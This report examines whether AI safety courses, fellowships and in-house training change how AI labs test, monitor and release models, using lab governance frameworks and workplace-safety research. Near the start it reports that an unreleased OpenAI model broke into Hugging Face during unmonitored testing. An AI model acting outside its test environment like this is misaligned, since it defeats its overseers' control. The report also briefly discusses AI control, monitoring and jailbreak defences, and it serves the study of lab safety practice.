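# Whether training individual staff changes safety practice in AI labs

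## The people, programmes and decisions in question

Charities, universities and AI labs train people in AI safety, which covers how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to test, monitor and restrain them. In this report, "AI labs" means companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that develop the most capable general AI models. The programmes' organisers and funders want them to produce new research and a larger pool of recruits. They also hope that labs will make safer decisions once more of their staff understand the risks. Whether labs do so depends on what happens after the training ends, inside a company with products to ship. No published study appears to have traced the whole path from training to a lab's decisions. Much of the relevant evidence comes from hospitals, aviation and industry.

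Suppose an engineer at a lab has just finished a safety course. The instructors explained that a capable model needs watching during a test because it may act outside the test environment, and nobody will find out in time unless something records its actions and raises an alert. The engineer returns to a team with a launch three weeks away and notices that nobody is monitoring one of its tests. What would have to happen for the lab to act differently?

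The case resembles real events. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since made a new kind of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20% extra computing. This requirement is relevant to the engineer's problem, because someone who notices a missing monitor often cannot switch one on without computing capacity and time that somebody else controls.

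### The five links

For the course to change what the lab does, five things have to happen in order.

1. **Learning.** The engineer understands why an unmonitored test is dangerous and can recognise one.
2. **Behaviour at work.** Weeks later, busy and back among colleagues who did not take the course, the engineer still checks whether monitoring is on. Researchers call this use of training on the job, over time, *training transfer*.
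3. **Speaking up.** The engineer tells someone who has the power to act.
4. **A manager's response.** That person postpones the test, finds the computing capacity, or takes the matter to somebody who can.
5. **Lasting routine.** The team's next test starts with monitoring on, even if the engineer has left the company.

A programme can succeed at one link and fail at the next. The engineer may pass the final quiz and never look at the monitoring settings again. A manager may agree and postpone one test, then let the next one run unmonitored a month later because no rule or checklist has changed. Only the last link changes the lab's organisational safety practice, meaning what it routinely does about risk: how it tests, monitors, delays, releases and reports, and who can stop a release.

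As an invented example, suppose each link holds half the time, given that the one before it held. One trained engineer then produces a lasting change about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). If ten engineers could each have spotted the missing monitor, training all ten raises the chance that at least one learns, checks and speaks up from about 13% to about 74%. But all ten speak to the same manager in the same company. If that manager's answer does not depend on who asks, and a good answer becomes routine only half the time, the chance of lasting change cannot exceed 25% however many engineers take the course. In practice, several people with the same worry may persuade a manager whom one could not, and a manager who brushes off the first engineer gives the other nine a reason to keep quiet.

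Trained staff may also be able to change practice without persuading a superior. An engineer who runs the test may be able to turn monitoring on without asking anybody. A former trainee who rises to a senior post may hold *decision rights*, the formal authority to approve, delay or stop something.

### Three kinds of programme

Outside courses and fellowships take in students and working professionals who may later join a lab. A course is typically some weeks of reading and discussion, and a fellowship is some months of supervised research. Their organisers can influence what participants know and, through hiring, who works in labs, but they have little influence over what happens afterwards. An instructor cannot tell participants whom to approach about an unmonitored test at a company they have not yet joined, and it may be a long time before participants can use what they learned.

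In-house training reaches people who already work at the lab. The lab can build it around its own tools, tests and reporting routes, which should make it easier to apply, but the lab also chooses what to leave out. The purpose can be narrow. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, commits the company to screening its employees and contractors and training them regularly. This commitment appears among the measures against insider threats, meaning staff who might steal or misuse the company's models. Such training may be worthwhile, but it has a different aim from equipping an engineer to question a launch.

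Training for managers is aimed at the people who hear safety concerns from staff. It might cover how to ask for bad news, how to respond to someone who brings it, and how to weigh a safety concern against a deadline. Managers also affect whether staff raise concerns at all, since staff watch how their manager treated the last person who spoke up. The value of this training depends on what the manager is free to decide, because a manager without authority over the launch date can respond well to a concern and still change nothing.

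### Who decides in an AI lab

Labs set out much of this in a *safety framework*, a published policy on which model capabilities require which tests and safeguards. One such framework, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic promises measures including automatic filters on dangerous requests, controls on who gets exemptions from the filters, and continual attempts to break its own safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of dangerous capability: "High", which requires safeguards before release, and "Critical", which also requires them during development.

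Most safety work starts low in the organisation. Research teams train the models and make many small choices about how to run a test. Safety teams design evaluations and safeguards and judge the results. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Internal specialists assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues then look for weak points in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the company's scaling policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead. After approving the report, they inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees.

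Two people ordinarily make the decision, but the board and the trust have a stronger role if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the ground that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. Both bodies must then explicitly approve the report. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside explanation of the policy, describes this as an additional commitment for special cases.

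OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee between its specialists and its executives, reviews the evidence on a model and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they designate, appoints its members for one-year terms and makes every final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. OpenAI states that this leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". A board committee may review decisions, and the board may reverse them. The people whose job is to know most about the risk therefore only advise, and the board, which can overrule the chief executive, is far from the daily work.

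These arrangements are changing. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model had to pass one safety review before moving from research to use by employees and another before public release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the conclusions.

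The people have changed as well. In July, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over the departing head's role. A month later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for the main risk areas all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, ETV Bharat, 2026). Whichever account is right, an engineer who learned in spring whom to approach might have needed to learn it again by autumn.

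Formal charts can also leave out who makes the decisions. OpenAI employees told the New York Times that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many day-to-day security decisions, and that the chief executive was not closely involved. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reprints that report, which also covers two employees' earlier warnings about unmonitored tests. The engineer with the launch date may find it more useful to know who really controls the schedule than to know the framework.

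Both companies let staff report possible breaches of their frameworks and promise to investigate. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports and offers more than one recipient. But filing a report does not give someone the authority to stop the test. The case may not even count as a breach, because a test can be unmonitored without breaking any written rule. OpenAI partly allows for this by inviting concerns about how it implements its framework as well as about violations. Changing the rule is harder. For its legal-compliance framework, OpenAI lists who may propose updates: the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the general counsel, two other chief officers and executive leadership. An engineer who wanted a permanent change to that framework would need one of them to propose it.

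### Culture, climate, voice and silence

Organisational researchers use the term *safety culture* for the shared values and habits that shape how an organisation treats risk. *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024), a National Academies report to the US aviation regulator, describes its core as the priority that an organisation gives to safety. The report draws on the organisational theorist Edgar Schein, who divided culture into three levels. The surface level is what people can see, such as office layout and who gets rewarded. The second is stated values, including written policies. The deepest is assumptions that people share so completely that they rarely put them into words. A lab can issue a safety framework and send everyone on a course within a quarter, but its staff may still assume that launch dates do not move.

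*Safety climate* is a narrower concept, meaning employees' shared view of how much safety counts when it conflicts with speed or output. Researchers measure it by survey, which is convenient, but the National Academies committee warns that culture and climate surveys capture only the surface, and only at one moment. The committee gives the example of a 2023 Federal Aviation Administration survey of staff in its Office of Aviation Safety, which certifies aircraft and pilots. Officials concluded that employees felt free to speak up without fear of retribution, but that leaders needed to explain their decisions better and the office needed to share lessons more widely. However, only 37% of staff responded, against 70% or more in comparable surveys at the US nuclear regulator, and staff who were afraid to speak up may have been less likely to respond.

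*Employee voice* means raising a concern or suggestion with someone who has the power to act on it, so complaining to an equally junior colleague does not count. *Employee silence* means withholding a concern that one could raise. An engineer who never noticed the missing monitor is therefore not silent in this sense. Better training might help that engineer, but it will do less for one who noticed and thought it wiser to say nothing.

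*Psychological safety*, a term associated with the management scholar Amy Edmondson, is a team's shared belief that nobody will punish or humiliate a member for speaking up. It is a property of the team, so the same engineer may speak freely in one group and keep quiet after moving to another. It also differs from safety climate. The members of a team may all feel free to object to a launch while knowing that it will go ahead even if they do.

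### Why a lab cannot install a safety culture

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, warn against treating culture as the missing part that will make a lab safer once it adds a course on speaking up and measures psychological safety. They compare AI development with disasters in aviation, nuclear power, spaceflight and finance, and borrow the sociologist Susan Silbey's point that engineers tend to regard culture as something like an operating system that can be installed. In their view, culture grows out of an organisation's history and its distribution of power. It affects which actions seem possible and legitimate to the people who work there, but they still have to carry out those actions themselves.

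Kroll and colleagues note that some kinds of team training can substantially improve safety when they help people get past hierarchy and rigid roles and build a shared picture of what the system is doing. A junior pilot may then feel able to override a senior one. In their view, whether the override holds depends on whether the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a larger catastrophe. If it has not, engineers have to win a new argument for each concern they raise, under pressure to meet a launch date.

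Two cases show how little it can help for staff merely to know about a risk. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching at temperatures lower than the rockets were designed for. Pressure at NASA and its contractor overrode the warnings. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department ran a test showing that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates, then responded by changing assumptions in its risk model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later. Appointing an official critic doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Experiments with devil's advocates have found limited effects when the dissent is insincere or when colleagues see it as a formality.

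The paper bases its argument on selected cases that ended badly. Organisations in which somebody spoke up, a manager listened and no disaster followed are investigated less often, so these cases cannot show how often speaking up works. The paper also does not measure the effect of any training programme in an AI lab, and it acknowledges that research on psychological safety and diversity has looked at productivity and profit more often than at safety. The Challenger case alone is enough to establish its narrower claim, that permission to object is separate from power over the outcome.

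Their positive example comes from the software industry, where engineers who keep large online services running often work with an *error budget*, an agreed limit on how much failure a service may have. A team that exceeds the limit has to delay new features. Executives can usually override the rule, but doing so has consequences, including a written review afterwards. Kroll and colleagues credit the method's success to a political effort that got leaders to commit before any particular launch was at stake. OpenAI's requirement to monitor its most capable training runs could work in a similar way. An engineer who finds the monitor off can point to the rule, and whoever wants to proceed without it has to explain why.

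## What AI safety courses and fellowships do, and what has been measured

The main programmes differ in how much time they take and how closely participants work with a lab's own researchers. Online courses such as BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* take the least time. BlueDot has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022. ARENA runs in-person training in London in the machine-learning skills that safety research requires. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a research fellowship that matches participants with mentors, some of whom work at labs. Anthropic has run its own fellowship since early 2025, and OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot fellowship in April.

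| Programme | Length | Size | Support for participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, technical course | 30 hours, over six days or six weeks | Discussion groups of around 8 | Free of charge |
| ARENA, summer 2026 | Five weeks, the first optional | 26 finished, from about 570 applicants | Housing |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks, with a possible extension of 6–12 months | About 120 fellows, from about 2,200 applicants | $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, housing and meals |
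| Anthropic fellowship | Four months | More than 200 fellows since early 2025 | Stipend and about $15,000 a month for computing |
| OpenAI fellowship | September 2026 to February 2027 | First cohort | Stipend and computing |

### How the programmes work

On the BlueDot course, participants read and write for two or three hours before each two-hour video discussion, led by an AI safety expert. They study how developers train models to follow instructions, how to test models for dangerous abilities, and *AI control*, which covers techniques for keeping a model from doing damage even if it tries to. Monitoring is one of those techniques, so the course could well teach an engineer why an unmonitored test is dangerous. BlueDot says it runs "a talent pipeline, not just a course". Its staff look for promising participants, introduce them to hiring managers and fellowship heads, and give small grants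 to those with a project in mind. It advertises labs' safety teams as one of the places participants might go on to work.

ARENA is closer to a technical boot camp. Participants program in pairs and spend a week each on neural networks, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), reinforcement learning and model evaluations, then finish with a project. The same skills are useful for building more powerful models, so ARENA's top selection criteria are technical aptitude and how likely an applicant is to choose safety work over general AI development. Its organisers hope to speed up participants' move into the field by giving them skills, contacts and confidence. The timetable doesn't cover raising a concern at work, which few people would expect from a course on programming neural networks.

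MATS fellows develop their own research projects with a mentor from a lab such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, or from an independent organisation or government institute. Each fellow also has a research manager, who checks in regularly and helps when a project stalls. During the 12-week programme, fellows write a research plan and present a poster. About three quarters then continue for another 6 to 12 months, if their mentor endorses them and reviewers who do not know their names approve the work. MATS believes that a shortage of talent is the main constraint on reducing AI risk, so it tries to increase the amount of necessary research by finding and training able people. In autumn 2026, it added a third yearly cohort, which lasted ten weeks and paid $5,000 a month.

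Anthropic's fellowship began as a pilot for 10 to 15 people. The company's researchers pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and develop it with a mentor, aiming to produce a paper or other public result. According to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, the stipend is $3,850 a week, and fellows mostly use open models and public interfaces rather than the company's internal infrastructure. OpenAI gives its fellows mentors and credits for using its models, but no access to internal systems. Fellows may therefore learn a lot about safety research from lab staff without seeing how the lab prepares a launch.

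Both companies present their fellowships as a way to produce safety research and develop talent. Over 35% of past Anthropic fellows have joined the company to work full-time on AI safety. But Anthropic's fellowships are no longer all about safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today* (2026), a university careers notice, lists Anthropic fellowship tracks in reinforcement learning and the performance of machine-learning systems alongside those in safety and security.

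### What labs disclose about training their own staff

Much less is public about in-house training. OpenAI promises its staff regular training, but on insider threats rather than on how to test a model safely.

AI companies' safety frameworks leave a lot open. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final decision. The scores cover documents rather than conduct, so a lab may do more than its framework commits it to. Anthropic has since revised its framework, and OpenAI is rewriting its own. Still, outsiders have little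 information for comparing how labs train their staff or finding out whether the training changes anything.

### What the evaluations counted

Jobs feature prominently in the results that the programmes publish. The best-known figure is that about 80% of MATS alumni work in AI safety or security, but the group it covers has changed over the past year. In its call for the summer 2026 cohort, MATS gave "about 80%" for alumni in general. For the autumn cohort, it gave 80% for people who had graduated before 2025. On its website, after applications for winter 2027 had closed, it gave 75% for alumni from before 2026. All three figures may be accurate, since recent graduates have had less time to find a job, but MATS does not explain how it calculated any of them.

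MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 people answered. It had supported 446 fellows by around the end of that year, so if it invited nearly all of them, a little over a quarter responded. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to take part, and treats the results as closer to an upper bound on its impact than to an estimate.

MATS broke down the answers of 106 respondents by cohort. Most reported at least one publication since the fellowship, but only 33% did in the latest cohort, which had had the least time to publish. Each cohort had only 4 to 20 respondents, so one or two more replies could change a percentage substantially. The employment figures are harder to use. Added up across cohorts, they come to about 95% of respondents at AI safety organisations and about 81% at frontier labs, so the two categories must overlap heavily. MATS's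 own commentary gives a lower range for work at AI safety organisations, 50–80% or more. The 81% is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of MATS alumni who work inside a lab.

The survey also asked alumni what accounted for MATS's effect on them. They mentioned greater research or technical skill most often (32 mentions), ahead of a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). MATS concludes that connections and validation mattered most, which is consistent with these counts if résumé, connections and references are grouped together, for a total of 75 mentions. If the fellowship mainly helps people get hired, it affects labs by changing which candidates they hire, and the candidates they would otherwise have hired may have known just as much about the risks.

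For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an independent study, Christopher Clay reviewed 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS and several focused on policy. About 80% of alumni appeared to be working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. This seems to support MATS's number, though Clay calls his result directional. He judged by eye what counted as safety work, without a formal definition, and used AI tools to extract some of the data. The dataset includes only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, which those who left the field may be less likely to do, and some were still on a fellowship at the time. Around 11% of the alumni did another fellowship after the one he studied, so some of the apparent careers in safety may be further training.

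BlueDot Impact says that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months of a course, but not how it counted them or what makes a role impactful. Elsewhere it says that it has trained over 10,000 people, of whom hundreds now work on making AI go well. These figures seem inconsistent, since a quarter of 10,000 is 2,500. The 25% may refer only to recent courses or to people who finished, or many of the roles may have been short. The figure is not much use for comparing BlueDot with anything else.

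ARENA's report on its summer 2026 course is the most candid about method and the only one that includes an attempt to measure learning. All 26 participants rated their competence out of ten before and after the course. The average rose from 3.0 to 6.0 in reinforcement learning and from 3.7 to 7.3 in model evaluations. Participants guessed that learning the whole syllabus alone would have taken them about 9.6 weeks. When ARENA asked whether their first ratings had been accurate, most thought so, but a significant minority said they had underrated themselves, which would make the improvement look larger than it was. It seems very likely that people learn a lot in five weeks of full-time programming with expert help. A test of skills such as finding the flaw in an evaluation would show how much.

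### Alumni who build more capable models

Some people who train in safety go on to work that makes AI more powerful. When a reader asked how many of the fellows in his dataset had done so, Clay estimated that 4.5%, around 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the teams explicitly devoted to safety. He did not break the figure down by company or role, so some of the 30 may be training larger models while others may work in policy or operations. Critics of these programmes would also count some of the work that safety teams do as making AI more powerful.

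A funder trying to add researchers to the safety field would count these 30 people as a loss, but one trying to change how labs behave could count them as a success. Some of them may be better placed to influence labs than their former classmates at non-profits, because the teams that train models and ship products make many of the everyday choices about testing. Their job titles on LinkedIn don't show whether they use their position this way.

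### What would have happened anyway

None of these evaluations has a comparison group, so they can't show how many participants would have entered AI safety anyway. Suppose 80 out of 100 former fellows work in the field. The fellowship moved ten people into it if 70 of them would have entered anyway, and 60 if only 20 would have.

Many participants were probably already heading into safety work. Six people left ARENA's summer course with full-time safety jobs, but all six had received their offers before it started. Eight of the 26 participants had come from safety jobs or fellowships. ARENA credits the course and its London office more directly with two hiring processes that were still under way when the course ended. Those two cases are probably more informative about the course's effect than the six jobs.

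MATS selects in a similar way. For its research-heavy "empirical" track in summer 2026, it gave applicants a score for research skill and multiplied it by 1.0 if their experience was directly relevant to the projects they had applied for, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.6 if it was distant. This is a sensible way to choose people who will do good research within 12 weeks, but it also favours the applicants who were most likely to enter the field anyway. Selection may therefore exaggerate the fellowship's effect. It may also hide an effect, because people with strong prospects have less to gain from a fellowship than the applicants MATS turns down.

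Some alumni believe they would not have done their later work without the fellowship. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, and has said that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". MATS says around 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety startups. Outside evaluators may influence labs in ways that junior employees can't, so helping to create them could be one of the more important effects of fellowships on labs. But MATS chose Hobbhahn's testimonial for an advertisement, and people who would have founded something anyway have no reason to write such a testimonial.

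The programmes should be able to make a better comparison with data they already hold. MATS's mentors rank their applicants, make offers to those at the top and put others on a waiting list. The last people to get an offer and the first to miss out are presumably quite similar, so comparing the two groups two years later would show much more clearly what the fellowship adds. However, MATS would have to follow up with unsuccessful applicants, who have no obligation to reply, and some of them will have joined another fellowship. Clay has asked for collaborators on this question and says that several heads of fellowships would like an answer.

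The evaluations count jobs, papers, start-ups and self-rated skills. None of them measures whether a former participant changed a test, a safeguard or a release date at a lab, and even a perfect comparison of careers would not show this. The closest thing to an example comes from Anthropic's fellowship, where one fellow developed a way to respond quickly to new *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Given a handful of attacks, the method could block whole classes of similar ones. Anthropic says this work became a key component of its ASL-3 deployment safeguards, a set of protections against misuse of its more dangerous models.

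If that is right, a fellow's work did change what a lab routinely does. But the claim comes from the lab's own advertisement for the fellowship, and a member of staff might have developed something similar without the fellow. Fellows also pick from projects that Anthropic's own researchers propose, so the company presumably wanted the method before anyone built it. Unlike in the engineer's case, nobody had to persuade a manager to accept a delay. The example is decent evidence that labs adopt useful tools from people they mentor, but we can learn little from it about whether they listen to people who bring them problems.

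To measure that, an evaluator could ask alumni who work at labs about a decision they tried to change and what happened, then check their accounts with a manager or against internal records. Confidentiality would complicate this, and labs would have to cooperate. Answers about failed attempts would be at least as valuable as answers about successes, and programs are less likely to publicize them.

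### Should people join a lab to influence it?

With so little measured, people who want AI to go well disagree about whether to work at a lab at all. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that many participants in these programmes consult, takes a middle position in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). It says that some lab jobs, particularly in safety research, security and the design of safety policies, are among the best available for reducing risk. It advises against most other lab jobs unless the applicant has great trust in the company's leadership.

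80,000 Hours thinks that an employee can become part of a company's "conscience", especially at a small company. But it says that changing a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason for taking a job, only a bonus for someone whose work is useful anyway. It also expects that people take criticism more seriously from someone who is very good at their job, and that arguing badly for caution can leave colleagues less convinced. This advice is closer to practical instruction in speaking up than anything on ARENA's timetable, but it is based on judgement and a few surveys of experts, not on a study of lab employees.

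Critics think even this concedes too much. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that someone who wanted to steer a lab would have to reach an influential position without adopting the company's outlook, push the company to act against its financial interests, and then survive the backlash. Many safety-minded people at OpenAI tried and ended up leaving. In the essay's words, "this game was already played, and the incentives won." Elmore (2025), in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, calls people who expect to influence a lab deluded.

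However, the essay uses a demanding test of influence. It claims that nobody who joins now will be in a position to slow down the development of superhuman AI. That is plausible, but a newcomer could still get one more test monitored. An engineer can often make a small change that doesn't burden colleagues. More disruptive changes are harder to make, and a measure that delays a launch starts to conflict with the incentives the essay describes. Much of the disagreement is about whether the small changes together justify helping the company in the meantime.

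In *What should you do next?*, 80,000 Hours has since made a more hopeful case to people who already work at labs, telling them that they have rare influence that "may disappear soon". It gives three examples from OpenAI. Employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and got clarifications and commitments. Jade Leung, who led governance work there, became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former policy researcher, founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote a widely read forecast. Leung and Kokotajlo had their influence after leaving, and the employees' success from inside concerned politics rather than how OpenAI tests or releases its models. The examples support the view that time at a lab can be valuable experience more strongly than they support joining one to change its safety practice.

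Staff in some jobs have less need to persuade colleagues, because their work is itself part of how the lab handles risk. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced a move from a large funder of AI safety work to Anthropic, to help design the character of its model, Claude, and the document that describes how Claude should behave. Someone in such a post still has superiors but doesn't have to begin by convincing another team that the subject deserves attention, though few graduates of a 30-hour course will be offered a post like this.

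The critics weigh any influence that people gain against the help they give the company. Safety research can speed up AI development. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers that rate well. This made models easier to control, but it also made chatbots far more marketable. 80,000 Hours accepts the example but guesses that much alignment research reduces risk overall. It rejects the excuse that somebody else would do the harmful work anyway, because a company that offers someone a job probably expects them to do it better than the next candidate. The same reasoning supports taking a safety job, if the work is as useful as it looks.

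Another worry is that respected people and programmes improve a lab's reputation. In the discussion of *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a commenter asked whether 80,000 Hours improves labs' reputations by recommending jobs at them. Fellowships could have a similar effect. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) points out that OpenAI announced its fellowship on social media hours after a New Yorker investigation reported that the company had dissolved two safety teams, though the timing may be a coincidence. A programme for outsiders without internal access is a poor substitute for a team inside the company, even if the fellows do excellent research, and the public may not notice the difference.

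Perhaps the most serious objection to relying on training is that the lab may change employees' views before they change its practice. Several people warned 80,000 Hours that staff can come to take risks less seriously because of the people around them, without having heard a good argument for doing so. High pay and shares that employees receive only if they stay make it harder to leave. 80,000 Hours doubts that people will reverse their views completely, and suggests keeping friends outside the company and enough savings to resign. It adds that new colleagues may also change someone's mind for good reasons. Nobody seems to have measured how often either kind of change happens. A programme could find out fairly cheaply by asking its alumni the same questions about risk before they join a lab and again a year or two later.

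## How much of what is taught reaches behaviour at work

Researchers have studied for decades how training affects people's work, mostly in factories, offices, farms and hospitals. Their findings bear on the second link in the engineer's case, which is whether someone who learned why an unmonitored test is dangerous still checks for monitoring weeks later.

### Four levels of outcome

Many evaluators sort the effects of training using Donald Kirkpatrick's four-level scale. *Nontechnical skills training in intensive care units*, a plan for a review of hospital research, defines the levels. *Reaction* is what participants think of the training. *Learning* is the knowledge, skills or attitudes they acquire. *Behaviour* is what they do differently at work, and *results* are measurable effects on the organisation, such as fewer incidents that harm patients.

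ARENA's before-and-after self-ratings belong to the second level of this scale. The jobs that most programmes count don't fit on it, because where people work doesn't show what they do there.

Trainers often have little reason to look beyond the first level. Baldwin, Ford and Blume, in *The State of Transfer of Training Research*, say that participants tend to enjoy a good course but may like it less if the trainer turns to the harder task of applying it at work. A trainer whose employer reads only the feedback forms can safely neglect that task. They also say, from their own experience of running courses, that trainees expect to apply much more than they later do. Trainees' answers on the last day are therefore a poor guide to whether a course will change their work.

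### What transfer depends on

Baldwin and Ford (1988), whose review shaped much of the later research, point out that for training to transfer, people must both retain what they learned and apply it outside the course. For example, an engineer who practised finding a gap in the course's software also has to spot the same gap in the lab's own software.

In their model, the trainee, the design of the course and the work environment affect how much people learn and remember, and can also directly affect whether they use what they learned. Two engineers who leave a course with identical knowledge can behave quite differently afterwards if one's manager asks about monitoring and the other's asks only about the launch date.

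In *The transfer of training*, Grossman and Salas (2011) picked out the factors with the strongest and most consistent evidence of affecting transfer, the use of training at work. Trainees transfer more if they are able, motivated and confident, and if they think the training is useful. One large meta-analysis, which pooled many earlier studies, found a correlation of 0.43 between cognitive ability and transfer, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Courses work better when they show people both good and bad ways of doing a task, let them make mistakes and learn to handle them, and resemble the workplace. Back at work, people need support from supervisors and colleagues, some follow-up, and a chance to use the skill.

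Baldwin and Ford identify three factors that affect whether training carries over to work: trainee characteristics, training design and the work environment. Selective programmes such as ARENA and MATS probably do well on the first and control the second, but they have almost no influence over the environment their trainees go on to work in. A lab that trains its own staff could work on all three.

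A better-designed course can feel worse to the people taking it. Baldwin and colleagues describe a college baseball team in which one group of players practised hitting 15 fastballs, then 15 curveballs, then 15 change-ups, while another group got the same 45 pitches in an unpredictable order. The first group hit better in practice, but the second hit better in games. Learners usually say they prefer the first method. By the same reasoning, engineers might learn more from an unmonitored test slipped into an exercise on something else than from an afternoon of exercises on monitoring, when everyone knows what to look for.

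A cheaper method is to have trainees decide exactly when and how they will apply what they have learned. In one study, sales managers who made such plans received higher scores for applying their training at work than those who didn't. Someone finishing an AI safety course could write, "Before I start a test on a model that can run code, I will check that somebody will receive the alerts." This would cost almost nothing, and the organisers could write to participants three months later to ask whether they had followed their plans.

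### How large the effects are

The broadest recent estimate for safety training comes from *How Does Training Contribute to Workplace Safety?* (Bisbey, Linhardt and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 666 effects from 157 independent studies across industries. Training in technical expertise and training in nontechnical skills both contributed to safety, though by different routes.

Their results are standardised effect sizes. An effect size of 1 means that the average trained person scores one standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals ordinarily differ) higher than the average untrained person. Researchers can use these units to combine scores on a quiz marked out of 20 with counts of safe actions on a building site, but the units are hard to picture.

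Effect sizes may be easier to understand as the chance that a randomly chosen trained person does better than a randomly chosen untrained one. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, that chance is Φ(*d*/√2), where *d* is the effect size and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The √2 is there because the gap between two random people varies more than one person's score does. Training that has no effect gives a chance of 50%.

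| Outcome | Effect size | Chance that the trained person or unit does better |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 1.18 | 80% |
| Transfer | 0.61 | 67% |
| All safety indicators | 0.26 | 57% |
| Organisational safety | 0.20 | 56% |
| Individual health and well-being | 0.15 | 54% |

Bisbey and colleagues also report an effect of 0.92 on trainees' reactions. The conversion makes little sense for this figure, because an untrained person has no course to react to. The average effect across reactions, learning and transfer is 0.78.

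The figure for transfer is encouraging, but many trained staff could still lapse. Suppose 30% of untrained engineers would check for monitoring before a test. If the tendency to check follows a bell curve, training with an effect of 0.61 would raise the share to about 53%, so nearly half would still not check. An effect of 0.20 would raise it only to 37%.

Bisbey and colleagues count organisational safety among the indicators of workplace safety and keep it apart from the health and well-being of individuals, so their figure of 0.20 concerns how safe the workplace as a whole is, presumably including such things as accident rates. That differs from a lab's organisational safety practice. A factory's accidents may fall because its workers have become more careful, while its rules and the people who can stop the production line stay the same. A lab could also start monitoring every test and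 see no difference in its incident record for years. The 0.20 is some evidence that training can make a whole workplace slightly safer, but we can't infer from it how likely a lab is to rewrite its release rules.

The figures in the table fall by half from learning to behaviour, and by two thirds from behaviour to results for the organisation. Each row draws on different studies, so these drops don't show how much of what people learn is lost at each stage. The studies that quizzed trainees may have covered different courses, industries and periods from those that counted accidents. To measure the loss, researchers would have to track the same trainees' learning, behaviour at work and accidents.

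Effect sizes would probably fall between quiz scores and accident records even if both were measured in the same group of trainees. A quiz covers exactly what the instructor taught, often on the same day, whereas accidents also depend on equipment, staffing and luck. If safe behaviour correlated at 0.3 with a workplace's accident record, and training worked only through behaviour, an improvement of 0.61 in behaviour would improve the record by only about 0.18 (0.61 × 0.3). That is close to the 0.20 in the table, and in this invented example the drop from 0.61 happens without anyone forgetting or ignoring the training.

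An earlier meta-analysis, *The effects of industry risk level on safety training outcomes* (Hutchinson, Luria and colleagues, 2022), found a similar range. Across 100 samples, training had the largest effect on safety knowledge, at 0.87, and the smallest on safety participation, at 0.25. Researchers in this field use "participation" for voluntary contributions to safety, such as helping colleagues or suggesting improvements, and "compliance" for following the rules. An engineer who asks for monitoring during a test when the lab's rules don't require it is participating. The smallest effect is therefore the most relevant to that engineer, although trials of courses on speaking up provide more direct evidence.

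### What randomised trials found

Workplaces that train their staff may be safer for other reasons, such as managers who care about safety. Robson, Stephenson and colleagues (2012), in *A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training*, avoided this problem by including only randomised trials, in which researchers decide by lot who receives which training. They found 22 from 1996 to 2007. Ten dealt with ergonomic hazards such as poor posture and heavy lifting, and office workers and healthcare staff were the most common participants.

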